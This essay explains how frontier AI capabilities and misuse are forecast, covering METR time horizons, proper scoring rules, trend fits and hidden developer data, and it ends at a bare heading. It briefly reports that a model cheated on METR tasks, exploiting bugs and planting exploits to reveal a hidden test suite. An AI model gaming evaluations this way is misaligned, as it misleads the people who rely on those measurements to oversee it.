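# Forecasting frontier AI capabilities and misuse when developers' plans are hidden

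## What a calibrated forecast is, and what outsiders cannot see

AI forecasting means assigning probabilities to what AI systems will be able to do by some date and to what people will do with them. Those who forecast frontier systems, the most capable at any given time, include researchers who extend measured trends, panels of specialists, traders on prediction markets, and superforecasters, who are generalists chosen for their unusually accurate records on past questions. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build these systems, test them in private, and decide when to release them and with which safeguards. As outsiders, these forecasters see only the products, the documents the companies publish, and what independent testers can measure.

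### One question, three ways to answer it

A typical question is "What is the longest 50% time horizon that METR will have measured for any AI system by the end of 2026?" METR is a nonprofit that tests AI systems, and a time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that a system completes at a stated success rate. As described in its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR estimates how long a human expert needs for each task, fits a logistic curve relating this duration to the system's chance of success, and finds the duration at which the curve crosses 50%.

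Ajeya Cotra, now a researcher at METR, answered the question in January 2026 and described her reasoning a month later in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* (2026). The best model at the time, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, managed tasks of about five hours. The trend since 2019 pointed to a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. Because growth might have sped up recently, she raised her middle guess to 24 hours.

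"24 hours" on its own is a point prediction, which doesn't show whether 30 hours would have surprised her. A probability forecast gives the chance of passing a threshold. On her numbers, the record had a 50% chance of passing 24 hours and a 20% chance of passing 40. A quantile forecast gives the values below which the outcome falls with stated probabilities. Hers were 15 hours at 20%, 24 at 50% and 40 at 80%.

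The last two forms give much the same information. On Manifold's *Best METR 50% Time Horizon in 2026*, a play-money prediction market, traders bet on a range of thresholds. At the start of February they gave a 79% chance to more than 14 hours, 53% to more than 20, 45% to more than 21 and 14% to more than 40. Together, the thresholds imply a median between 20 and 21 hours and an 80% quantile of roughly 34, a slightly lower and narrower forecast than Cotra's.

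Then Claude Opus 4.6 came out, and METR estimated its time horizon at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra then thought her forecast was much too conservative. She now guessed that time horizons would exceed 100 hours by December, if anyone could still measure them.

### Who decides what happened

A forecast can be scored only once somebody can say how the question turned out. The rules for deciding this are called resolution criteria, and on AI questions they fail more often than one might expect.

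METR warned that its task suite could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, where nearly four-fifths of Cotra's probability lay. In its June 2026 summary of tests on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) also reported that the measured horizon depended heavily on how its staff detected and treated cheating, meaning exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one case the model put exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal a hidden test suite. A forecasting question has to specify in advance whether a task completed by cheating counts, or two honest judges will resolve the question differently.

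METR then changed the tasks it uses to measure time horizons. On 20 November 2026, six weeks before the question closed, it published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, METR added tasks far longer than the old ones, as well as more open-ended ones. Manifold's rule for the horizon question names only the longest horizon "as measured by METR". The rule for Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?* also covers new suites, which count if they are clear successors with comparable difficulty at the same task length, but someone still has to judge whether the difficulty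 is comparable.

Some questions can't be settled by measurement, so the organisers use a vote. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), panelists gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that artificial general intelligence exists. The definition is fairly strict, requiring a system to do better than a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Taken literally, the answers are forecasts of what the panel will believe, and a system could meet the definition while the panel is still arguing about it.

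Newsroom America reports that in the November tests, models designed new AI evaluations, and the METR researchers who scored them found none useful. So someone could forecast the horizon on software tasks perfectly, under any resolution rule, and still misjudge how close AI is to doing research without people.

### Calibration and sharpness

A forecaster is calibrated if events happen about as often as the stated probabilities imply, so that about 70% of the events given a 70% probability happen. Sharpness is how concentrated the forecasts are. *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) notes that sharpness depends only on the forecasts, whereas calibration also depends on the outcomes. It recommends making forecasts as sharp as possible while keeping them calibrated.

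An example with made-up numbers shows why forecasts should be calibrated and also separate likely cases from unlikely ones. Of 200 questions of the form "will this model pass this test within three months?", 60 turn out yes. A forecaster who says 30% every time is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't help anyone tell which models are more likely to pass. Her colleague says 90% on 50 of the questions, of which 45 come true, and 10% on the other 150, of which 15 come true. He is also calibrated, and his forecasts do distinguish the models likely to pass from those likely to fail.

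Gneiting and colleagues showed that a check of calibration alone can fail badly at telling good forecasts from poor ones. In each of 10,000 simulated rounds, a computer drew a current state, loosely like the day's weather, and then an outcome scattered around that state. An ideal forecaster saw the state and issued exactly the right distribution. A "climatological" forecaster ignored it and always issued the long-run distribution, which has twice the variance (so a 90% interval about 4.7 units wide, against 3.3). The standard check records how much probability the forecaster placed below each outcome. For a calibrated forecaster, these numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1. Both forecasters passed, and so did a third whose distribution was wrong in every round, because the errors almost exactly cancelled over the whole run.

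### Three scores

A single number that rewards both calibration and sharpness has to come from a proper scoring rule, one under which a forecaster does best, in expectation, by reporting what she believes. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, credit Brier, in 1950, with the first attempt at a rule that a dishonest forecaster could not "play". For a stated probability $p$, with $y=1$ if the event happens and $y=0$ if it does not, the Brier score is

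$$(p-y)^2$$

and lower is better. If the event happens, a forecast of 80% scores $(0.8-1)^2=0.04$ and a forecast of 30% scores $(0.3-1)^2=0.49$.

Because the Brier score squares the error, forecasters do best by reporting what they believe. Suppose a forecaster believes an event is 70% likely. If she reports 70%, her expected score is $0.7\times0.09+0.3\times0.49=0.21$. If she exaggerates to 100%, it rises to 0.30, which is worse because lower scores are better. Under the absolute error $|p-y|$, she would do better by exaggerating, with an expected score of 0.30 instead of 0.42.

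Averaged over many questions, the Brier score splits into parts. In the notation of *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition for probabilistic verification* (2026), with $F$ for the forecast and $Y$ for the outcome,

$$\text{Brier}=\underbrace{\mathrm{E}\big[(F-\mathrm{E}[Y|F])^2\big]}_{\text{reliability}}-\underbrace{\mathrm{Var}(\mathrm{E}[Y|F])}_{\text{resolution}}+\underbrace{\mathrm{Var}(Y)}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

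Reliability is the penalty for bad calibration, and resolution (unrelated to resolution criteria) is the credit for telling cases apart. In the example of 200 questions, the uncertainty is $0.3\times0.7=0.21$, which is also the score of the forecaster who always says 30%. Her colleague has a resolution of 0.12, which lowers the score to 0.09. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) uses the uncertainty term as the benchmark because a useful forecast has to score below it.

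The logarithmic score is minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened:

$$-\ln p \ \text{ if the event happens},\qquad -\ln(1-p)\ \text{ if it does not}$$

Under the log score, a forecast of 80% scores 0.22 if the event happens, and a forecast of 30% scores 1.20. The log score differs most from the Brier score for extreme forecasts. If an event happens after someone gave it a 0.1% chance, the Brier score is 0.998, hardly worse than the 0.980 for a forecast of 1%. The log scores are 6.9 and 4.6, and a forecast of zero scores infinity. Waghmare and Ziegel note that the forecasting site Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and that Metaculus, another forecasting site, uses the log score.

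Quantile forecasts need the quantile score, also called the pinball score. For a stated quantile $q$ at level $\tau$ and an outcome $y$ it is

$$\tau\,(y-q)\ \text{ if } y\ge q,\qquad (1-\tau)\,(q-y)\ \text{ if } y<q$$

Suppose the forecast's 90% quantile, $q$, is 10. If the outcome is 14, the loss is $0.9\times4=3.6$. If it is 8, the loss is $0.1\times2=0.2$. Each unit by which the outcome exceeds $q$ adds nine times as much loss as each unit by which it falls short, which is the right ratio for a value that the outcome should exceed one time in ten. At the true 90% quantile, raising $q$ slightly adds 0.1 per unit to the loss in nine cases out of ten and reduces it by 0.9 per unit in the tenth. These changes cancel on average, so moving $q$ does not lower the expected loss.

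Anyone who scores fast-growing quantities in raw hours is mostly scoring the fast-growth outcomes, and might do better to score doublings. If the best horizon at the end of 2026 were 30 hours, Cotra's three January quantiles would lose a total of 8 points. If it were 100 hours, they would lose 103.

### Four things an outsider does not know

A forecaster has to combine four unknowns to estimate the probability that somebody will use an AI system to carry out a major cyberattack by the end of next year. The evidence for each unknown is different.

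The most studied unknown is how fast capability grows. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, say progress to 2030 could plausibly slow or plateau, continue at its current rate, or accelerate dramatically. Most of this uncertainty may come from a lack of understanding rather than from irreducible chance like that of a coin toss. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* contrasts AI with sport, where leagues go to great lengths to keep results uncertain. In one set of sports data, prediction markets beat a constant forecast of 50% by only 0.04 Brier points; professional forecasters on Metaculus, working mostly on geopolitics, beat it by 0.13. The essay suggests that a question like whether AI will take most human jobs by 2050 might contain almost no irreducible chance, since someone who truly understood AI and economics could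 nearly work out the answer. The same seems plausible for capability growth, but this is little help today because nobody has that understanding.

Not knowing what a developer already has but hasn't shown is a different sort of ignorance, because somebody does know the answer. When METR's staff studied how much AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic, the company redacted most of the evidence they found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A forecaster who works only from public models may be extrapolating from a point the developer has already passed.

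Next comes what the developer will decide to do. Late in 2026 OpenAI abandoned the planned rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns, as Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports. On 17 November it launched GPT-6.2 Astra instead, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). No curve of benchmark scores contained either event. (The same article mentions the prices of GPT-6.1 Sol, a sibling model, so a question about the release of "GPT-6.1" would have needed some careful wording.)

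Finally, outsiders cannot see what would-be misusers intend and can carry out. A model that can help with an attack does harm only when someone wants to attack, gets access to the model, and has the skill and patience to do what the model cannot. Bengio and colleagues find that AI-assisted scams, fraud and blackmail are well documented, but that systematic data on their frequency and severity remain limited. They cite AI companies' own security analyses as evidence that criminals and state-linked groups use AI in cyberattacks.

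### Why a decision is not a dice roll

A forecaster can put a probability on a developer's decision, such as 20% for a pause, but that number expresses the forecaster's ignorance, not chance variation. More testing can estimate the spread of a noisy benchmark result, whereas a board's decision on whether to delay a release has no such spread, because the situation has never occurred before in quite that form. The decision can change in a day, after one bad test or one rival's launch, and many outsiders' forecasts will then all be wrong in the same direction at once.

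Publishing a forecast can change the outcome, because developers can read it and respond. Suppose a dangerous capability would reach the public with probability 80% if there were no warning, and the developer grows more cautious as the published estimate $p$ rises, so that the true probability is $0.8-0.5p$. The only forecast that stays correct once published is the solution to $p=0.8-0.5p$, which is about 53%. Suppose instead that the developer adds safeguards that cut the probability to 10% if the published estimate is 50% or more, and otherwise does nothing. Then no published forecast can be correct, because a forecast below 50% leaves the true probability at 80% and a forecast of 50% or more lowers it to 10%. A forecaster can avoid this problem by estimating a conditional probability, such as the probability if no developer deliberately slows down, but that estimate no longer predicts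 what will actually happen.

Some writers want developers to change course in response to a forecast. The blogger thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reads METR's study of Anthropic as a sign that AI systems able to improve themselves without people may be less than a year away, but adds that the companies could choose to stop. If they did, the forecast would score badly, though he would presumably welcome their decision.

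### Rare disasters and things that happen once

Everything above about calibration assumes a long run of outcomes. Gneiting and colleagues define calibration as a limit over an endless sequence of forecasts, but the events people most want forecasts of don't come in sequences.

If a catastrophe has a constant 1% chance of happening each year, the chance of ten years without one is 90%. At 3% a year, that chance is still 74%, and at 10% it is 35%. A decade without disaster therefore does little to show whether a forecast of 1% or 3% is more accurate. An observer would need about 300 independent quiet years, or 300 independent events of the same kind, to reject a rate of 1% at the usual 95% level. Independent forecasts are also hard to find. Thirty forecasts that all depend on how fast AI improves in one year provide about as much evidence as one independent forecast, not thirty.

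Even with a hundred cases, which forecaster looks better can depend on the scoring rule. Suppose one event in a hundred happens. One forecaster said 0.1% every time, which is ten times too low, and another said 3%, which is three times too high. The first does slightly better on the Brier score (0.0100 to 0.0103, where lower is better), but the second does better on the log score (0.065 to 0.070, where lower is also better). Waghmare and Ziegel note that different proper scoring rules can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data. The log score seems the better choice for catastrophes, since the difference between one in a hundred and one in a thousand is most of what a policymaker needs to know.

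Calibration is even harder to judge for a one-off milestone. A threshold can be passed for the first time only once, and a forecast of 60% is compatible with either result. Cotra gave a one-in-five chance that the record in her question would end above 40 hours, so that outcome would not prove she was badly calibrated.

The usual substitute is to test forecasters on many ordinary questions and then trust them on unusual ones. Some AI forecasts have been scored. For instance, Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecast was mostly close on benchmarks related to AI research. But those questions resolved within about a year, based on test scores. Doing well on them is some evidence of skill at forecasting a biological attack, but it's hard to say how much.

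Prevention also makes the record harder to interpret. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. If no AI-assisted biological attack follows, the safeguards may have worked, the models may never have been much help, or nobody may have tried. A forecaster who gave such an attack a 5% chance would get the same score in all three cases.

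## Extrapolating measured trends, and what the error bars leave out

Most quantitative forecasts of AI capability begin with a trend line. Forecasters take measurements of a series of models on one scale, fit a line to them and extend it, which is roughly how Cotra arrived at her 24-hour figure. The method assumes that whatever has been driving the improvement will continue, but it doesn't require a theory of why AI improves. It also produces error bars, which are easy to mistake for the full uncertainty. In a January note (METR, 2026), one of the original time-horizon paper's main authors warned that many people overstate how precise the measurements are.

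### How METR gets from tasks to a time horizon

Time Horizon 1.1, the suite METR used for most of 2026, has 228 tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person about a second, and none takes more than 30 hours. A program can check every result.

To time the tasks, METR hires contractors with an average of about five years of relevant experience and takes the geometric mean of the times from their successful attempts (an average on a logarithmic scale, which keeps one very slow attempt from dominating). If a task has no usable times, a researcher estimates its length.

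Each AI model then attempts each task several times, typically eight, and each attempt counts as a pass or a fail. In a March 2026 note on its modelling choices, METR (2026) gives the curve that it fits to the results:

$$p=\sigma\big(\beta(\ln h-\ln t)\big),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here $t$ is the human time for a task and $p$ is the model's chance of passing it. The fitted values of $h$ and $\beta$ are those that make the observed passes and failures most likely. When $t=h$, $p$ is 50%, so $h$ is the 50% time horizon. The slope $\beta$ sets how quickly $p$ falls as tasks get longer. Some tasks are near-variants of each other, so METR weights each task by one over the square root of the number of tasks in its family.

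The same curve gives an 80% horizon of $h\,(1/4)^{1/\beta}$. For Claude Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon is about 12 hours and the 80% horizon is about 70 minutes, which implies a $\beta$ of roughly 0.6. The model therefore fails one time in five on tasks of little more than an hour. This is part of Marcus's complaint in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that a 50% success rate doesn't address reliability at all.

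The 50% chance of success is an average across tasks, and the model's chance on any one task can be much higher or lower. METR looked at GPT-5's results on tasks close to its horizon, between 90 minutes and three hours. The model always passed about a third of them, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

METR computes its confidence intervals with a bootstrap. It draws task families at random from the suite, with repeats allowed, then draws tasks within those families and attempts within those tasks, and refits the curve. It repeats this many times, and the middle 95% of the resulting horizons is the confidence interval. For Claude Opus 4.5, Time Horizon 1.1 (METR, January 2026) gives a horizon of 320 minutes, with an interval from 170 to 729. The interval represents sampling error, meaning how much the estimate would vary if METR had picked other tasks of the same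 kind.

### One model, three doubling times

To fit a doubling time, METR plots the logarithm of the horizon against each model's release date, using the models that were at the frontier when they came out, and draws a straight line. If the line rises by one doubling every $d$ days, the projected horizon $x$ days after a model with horizon $h_0$ is

$$h_0\times 2^{x/d}$$

The January release gives different values of $d$ depending on where the fit begins. This is what they imply for a model released one year after Opus 4.5, that is, in November 2026:

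| Start of the fit | Doubling time | Doublings in a year | Projected 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 1.9 | 19 hours |
| 2023 | 131 days | 2.8 | 37 hours |
| 2024 | 89 days | 4.1 | 93 hours |

(The last row uses METR's unrounded figure, 88.6 days.) Every row has the same starting point, method and measurements, but the answers differ nearly fivefold.

METR's published 95% interval for the 131-day doubling time is 107 to 161 days, which gives 26 to 57 hours. Keeping the doubling time at 131 days and varying the starting point across the interval for Opus 4.5 gives 20 to 84 hours. Neither range quite includes the 19 or 93 hours that come from starting the fit in another year.

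I don't think the data can settle which year is right.

A fit to data from 2019 onward has the most data points, but many of them come from models that could only do tasks lasting seconds or minutes. A fit from 2024 onward reflects how developers build models now, but uses only a few data points. A forecaster can put weight on all three fits, which gives a wider forecast than any single fit. Cotra's 80th percentile was 40 hours, so she gave the fastest fit fairly little weight.

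The next result seemed to fit the fast trend line. Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months after Opus 4.5 with more than twice the horizon, a doubling time of about 65 days. But the interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours, and its low end is almost exactly the point estimate for Opus 4.5. Lee (2026), in *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, concludes that the apparent acceleration could be real or a statistical artifact. The ranking of the two models is more certain than the intervals suggest, because both attempted largely the same tasks and a lucky draw of tasks would have helped both. The size of the gap remains unclear.

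### Errors in the model

A bootstrap repeats the same analysis on resampled data, so it can't reveal a mistake in the analysis. METR found such a mistake in early 2026. Its fitting procedure included a penalty on $\beta^2$ that made every curve a little too shallow. A strong model passes most of the tasks, so the data constrain its curve mainly at shorter task lengths, and a shallower curve reaches 50% at a longer length. When METR removed the penalty on 3 March, its estimates of recent models' 50% horizons fell by up to 20%.

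Even the corrected curve implies that a strong model will almost never fail a very short task. Models occasionally do, and those failures flatten the whole fitted curve. METR tested this by refitting the curve as if Opus 4.6 had passed every task under 15 minutes. The model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the hypothetical results were strictly better than the real ones.

The lengths of the tasks are uncertain too. METR had timed people on only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and estimated the rest. It believes 80% of its estimates are within a factor of four of the true length. When estimates are noisy, the longest ones are likely to be too high, which inflates the horizons of the strongest models. To gauge the effect, METR added more noise to the task lengths, measured how the horizons changed, and extrapolated back to zero noise. It stresses that this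 correction is very uncertain.

| Analysis of Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Standard method, after the March correction | 11 h 59 min |
| Only tasks that METR has kept private | 7 h 11 min |
| All tasks, adjusted for noisy task lengths | 7 h 38 min |
| Private tasks, adjusted for noisy task lengths | 5 h 20 min |

Nearly all of the drop on private tasks comes from a few machine-learning problems on which Opus 4.6 did very well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them, and METR suspects the drop mostly shows how much a few tasks can affect the result.

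All these figures lie within the interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, so METR is right that reasonable choices mostly stay inside it. But nearly all the adjustments lower the estimate, and a forecaster who treats 12 hours as the centre of the evidence misses this. The effect on a forecast is limited, because at a doubling time of 131 days, starting from 5 hours 20 minutes instead of 12 hours delays every later milestone by about five months. An error in the doubling time matters more the longer the forecast.

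Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, questions whether doubling a time horizon represents the same increase in difficulty everywhere on the scale. He reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty for an AI rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. He found that difficulty hardly rises between about 2 and 30 minutes of human time, but rises almost linearly elsewhere on the logarithmic scale. Extending an AI's time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

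This especially affects the fast line. GPT-4o, from 2024, had a horizon of about 6 minutes, so models crossed most of the easy stretch during the period used to calculate the 89-day figure. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet (60 minutes, February 2025) to Opus 4.5, both beyond the easy stretch, the doubling time is about 113 days. That rate would give about 50 hours for November 2026 instead of 93, though two models are weak evidence for a trend.

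### When the instrument changes

METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and revised 53 when it updated its old suite to Time Horizon 1.1. When it re-tested the same models on the new suite, its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. Its estimate of the doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131. The two fits use slightly different sets of models, but METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a somewhat different distribution of difficulty, and so reflect a somewhat different trend.

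In the single-author preprint *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) compared seven systems measured on both suites and found that one doubling on the old scale corresponds to about 1.2 doublings on the new one (95% interval 1.02 to 1.39). That would shorten a 165-day doubling time to about 137 days, which is most of the change METR saw. But seven systems are very few for this estimate. Costa calculates that reliably detecting a 10% difference in scale would take about 31.

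The suite also has a 16-hour ceiling. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. If a model passes nearly every task, it fails too few to show where its success rate falls to 50%, so the top of the interval depends mostly on the assumed shape of the curve.

Horizon estimates also depend on how testers score cheating. In June, METR gave three estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol, one for each way of scoring the attempts in which the model had cheated. As a made-up example, suppose a model passes 40% of 16-hour tasks honestly, cheats on 20% and fails the rest. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if testers discard those attempts, and 60% if they count them as passes. With a slope like that of Opus 4.6, the corresponding horizons are about 8, 16 and 31 hours. A bootstrap interval for any one of these estimates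 would not include the uncertainty about which scoring rule to use.

The longer tasks in the November update by Kinniment and colleagues should help raise the ceiling on what the suite can measure. They also change the suite again, so joining the new results to the old trend line will require enough models measured on both versions. Some of the new tasks call for judgement, and Newsroom America reports that models did worse than people on one of these, scoring philosophical arguments. A suite with more tasks of that kind would produce a different trend.

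In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin objects that the tasks are contrived and that METR based its human times on a very small and biased sample of people. METR concedes much of the first point, acknowledging that its tasks are cleaner than real work and that its contractors lack the context an employee would have. If the human times are all too long by the same factor, the doubling time is unaffected. The more serious possibility is that AI is improving faster on clean tasks than on messy ones.

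### The Epoch Capabilities Index as a second yardstick

The research organisation Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The statistical model is similar to METR's. It treats a model's score on a benchmark as

$$\sigma\big(\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)\big)$$

where $C_m$ is the capability of model $m$, $D_b$ is the difficulty of benchmark $b$, and $\alpha_b$ sets how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. METR takes difficulty from human working time, whereas Epoch estimates it from the scores themselves. Because benchmarks overlap in the models they cover, the index can compare two models that never took the same test. Its units are arbitrary, so a difference of ten points has a meaning but "10% more capable" does not.

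The two measures agree fairly well. Naam's rule of thumb, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, is that five points on the index correspond to one doubling of METR's 80% horizon. Epoch estimates that the frontier has advanced 14 points a year since late 2024. By Naam's rule, that is 2.8 doublings a year, or one every 130 days, which is almost exactly METR's trend since 2023. Marcus also points out that Mythos was not far off trend on the index when METR's graph was causing alarm.

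Agreement between the two is weaker evidence than it looks, because both rely mostly on tasks that a computer can mark. Naam compares them with what AI companies report about their own work. He estimates that models succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes inside Google and 16 minutes inside OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figures upwards for unclear tasks and faulty tools. The index implies a horizon of roughly 9 hours, 33 times the OpenAI figure.

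Naam also argues that real-world horizons are growing far more slowly than the trend lines. The measured growth depends heavily on the success rate chosen. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), its agents' success on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and on tasks of four to eight hours from 13% to 35%. Fitting METR's curve to these figures, using the midpoint of each band on a log scale, gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and 2 hours 13 minutes in October, a doubling every five months, which is close to the benchmark trends. The 80% horizon on the same curves grows only from about 13 minutes to 16.

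This is a rough calculation, and the 80% figures lie far below the shortest tasks it uses. OpenAI's staff may also have given the agents harder tasks as the agents improved. Still, the calculation suggests that Naam's gap in level is real, while the gap in growth depends on how much reliability a job requires.

### A benchmark forecast with a backtest

A forecaster can test an extrapolation method by fitting it to earlier data and checking how well it predicts later data. In *Forecasting frontier language model agent capabilities* (February 2025), Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues tested six methods this way on 38 language models. To forecast the performance of AI agents, they used a two-step method that predicts a model's Elo rating (a score based on which of two models' answers people prefer) from its release date, then predicts its benchmark result from that rating.

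Their best-known forecast concerned SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs to fix. They predicted that by the beginning of 2026, agents with a simple setup would solve 54% of the bugs and the best agents 87%. In November 2025 Anthropic reported 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5, and the strongest models had passed 70% even with a minimal setup. So the forecast was about six points too high for the best agents and more than 15 points too low for agents with a simple setup.

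The forecast that proved too low is the more instructive miss. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their method did not account for recent gains from letting models compute for longer before answering, and so might be too conservative. They also expected a 33-point gap between simple and elaborate setups, but it shrank to about ten points as models began doing work that the setup used to do. A backtest on older models could not have revealed either change, because both were only beginning.

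### The AI Futures Model

A trend line can give a date for a benchmark score, but most people want a date for a capability with real-world consequences. The AI Futures Project, which published the scenario AI 2027, forecasts when an "Automated Coder" will arrive. This is an AI so useful that the leading AI company would sooner dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

The model's central quantity is effective compute, the computing power used in training multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. If a new algorithm lets a developer reach the same capability with a quarter of the computing power, effective compute quadruples without any new chips. The model projects effective compute forward, including the speed-up from AI's contribution to research, to estimate when it will reach the level an Automated Coder would need.

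Nobody knows that level, so the model needs an anchor to set it. The original version used METR's time horizons. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) acknowledge in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it is unclear which horizon would correspond to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one would. People also disagree about how sharply horizons will bend upwards as effective compute grows. In August 2026 they added two alternative anchors, one based on AI companies' revenue and one on coding uplift (how many times faster engineers at AI companies work with AI than without it). Each author gives the three anchors his own weights, and the model combines them into a forecast.

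The uplift anchor is their favourite, and a simplified version fits in one line. Let $u$ be today's uplift, $U$ the uplift at which an Automated Coder arrives, and $d$ the time in which $u-1$ doubles. The wait is then

$$d\,\log_2\frac{U-1}{u-1}$$

Kokotajlo's median estimates are an uplift of 2 today, an uplift of 20 at arrival and a doubling time of five months. The uplift's excess over 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or about 21 months, so the simple model gives May 2028.

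The answer depends heavily on an uplift that nobody has measured well. A METR study found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought was too low because developers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. If today's uplift were 1.2, the same formula would give May 2029, and at 1.04 it would give spring 2030. An Anthropic staff survey in April 2026 averaged 4. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR regarded later informal polls at Anthropic, with answers of up to 12, as very weak evidence, because people had answered with little thought and speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

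Lifland and colleagues are somewhat encouraged that all three anchors predict similar dates. But all three feed into the same projection of effective compute, and the same people chose the parameters, so an error there would move all the dates together.

Their own final forecasts are much more cautious than that agreement might suggest. In August, their medians ran from November 2027 to January 2030, assuming that AI progress goes as fast as is technically feasible, and Lifland's 80% range ran from June 2027 to October 2070. That range includes his doubts about whether the model is right at all, which he had to add by judgement rather than by bootstrap. *Quickly, There's No Time*, by thezvi, reports that the group has shortened its timelines since August.

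### Why the missing data are not missing at random

The AI Futures Model assumes that effective compute drives capability. Costa tried to examine such links with public data and found that the data mostly don't exist. He assembled a record of 62 AI systems up to 12 August 2026, of which 27 are closed and 35 are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download them. Only seven systems, all closed, have both an estimate of training compute and a METR horizon. The open-weight systems all have a compute estimate, but none has a METR horizon. Of the closed systems, 26 have a METR horizon, but 19 have no compute estimate, including all those released in 2026.

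METR's Time Horizon 1.1 programme produced 52 (73%) of the 71 quantitative results in the record. These seem to be just the 50% and 80% time horizons of the same 26 systems, so an error in METR's tasks would affect all of them.

Costa chose the systems for this analysis and doesn't claim to cover the whole field. His selection probably explains some of METR's dominance, since 26 of his 27 closed systems have METR horizons. It is less likely to explain the lack of overlap between compute and capability data, which follows from what companies disclose and what METR tests.

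Statisticians call data missing at random if, given everything observed, the chance that a value is missing doesn't depend on the value itself. An analyst can then fill the gaps using similar cases. For example, if a laboratory loses every tenth sample to a faulty freezer, the remaining samples are a fair guide to the lost ones. Costa considers the missing compute figures "unlikely to be ignorable", because disclosure depends on the developer, the date and whether the model is open. Analysts also lack suitable similar cases, since the open-weight systems have no METR horizons to compare.

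Companies also have reasons to withhold the values that would change a forecast. When METR studied research at Anthropic, the company said its redactions removed confidential information that could accelerate other developers. Under that rule, the more a finding reveals about how to make faster progress, the more likely it is to be redacted. Companies also decide whether to give organisations like METR access, as Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) notes.

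The Anthropic study gives a rare view of how missing data can affect a trend. METR measured progress on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index and included unreleased models, three of which had finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR found that scores since October 2025 had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic's earlier figure, without the newest unreleased models, was 1.7. thezvi observes that someone who saw only the public models could reasonably have concluded that scores jumped once, at Mythos, and that the underlying rate hadn't changed. That conclusion is hard to sustain when the internal models are included.

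The hidden results may sometimes be no better than the public ones, since a company may also keep quiet about failed training runs. Naam notes that some of Anthropic's public acceleration came from catching up with the frontier. OpenAI's internal version of the index shows a smaller difference, 16.4 points a year since August 2025 against Epoch's 14, according to the Russian-language article *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

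Delays in release can distort a trend even if every model eventually comes out. Suppose the best internal model's time horizon doubles every 131 days. If developers always release models six months after finishing them, the public trend has the right slope, but the best internal model's time horizon is always 2.6 times that of the best public model. If the delay grows from three months to nine over a year, the public sees only six months of progress in that year, and the doubling time appears to be 262 days. A shrinking delay would make progress look faster than it is. An outsider who sees the doubling time change can't tell from the public scores whether the pace of research or the release delay has changed.

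## Panels of experts and superforecasters

Trend lines use only published measurements. Expert elicitation, a structured procedure for getting probabilities or ranges from specialists, can also draw on what they have learned at work but never written down. The Forecasting Research Institute has run one such exercise, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), roughly every month since June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes its design and its first three surveys, or "waves".

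### Who answers, and who doesn't

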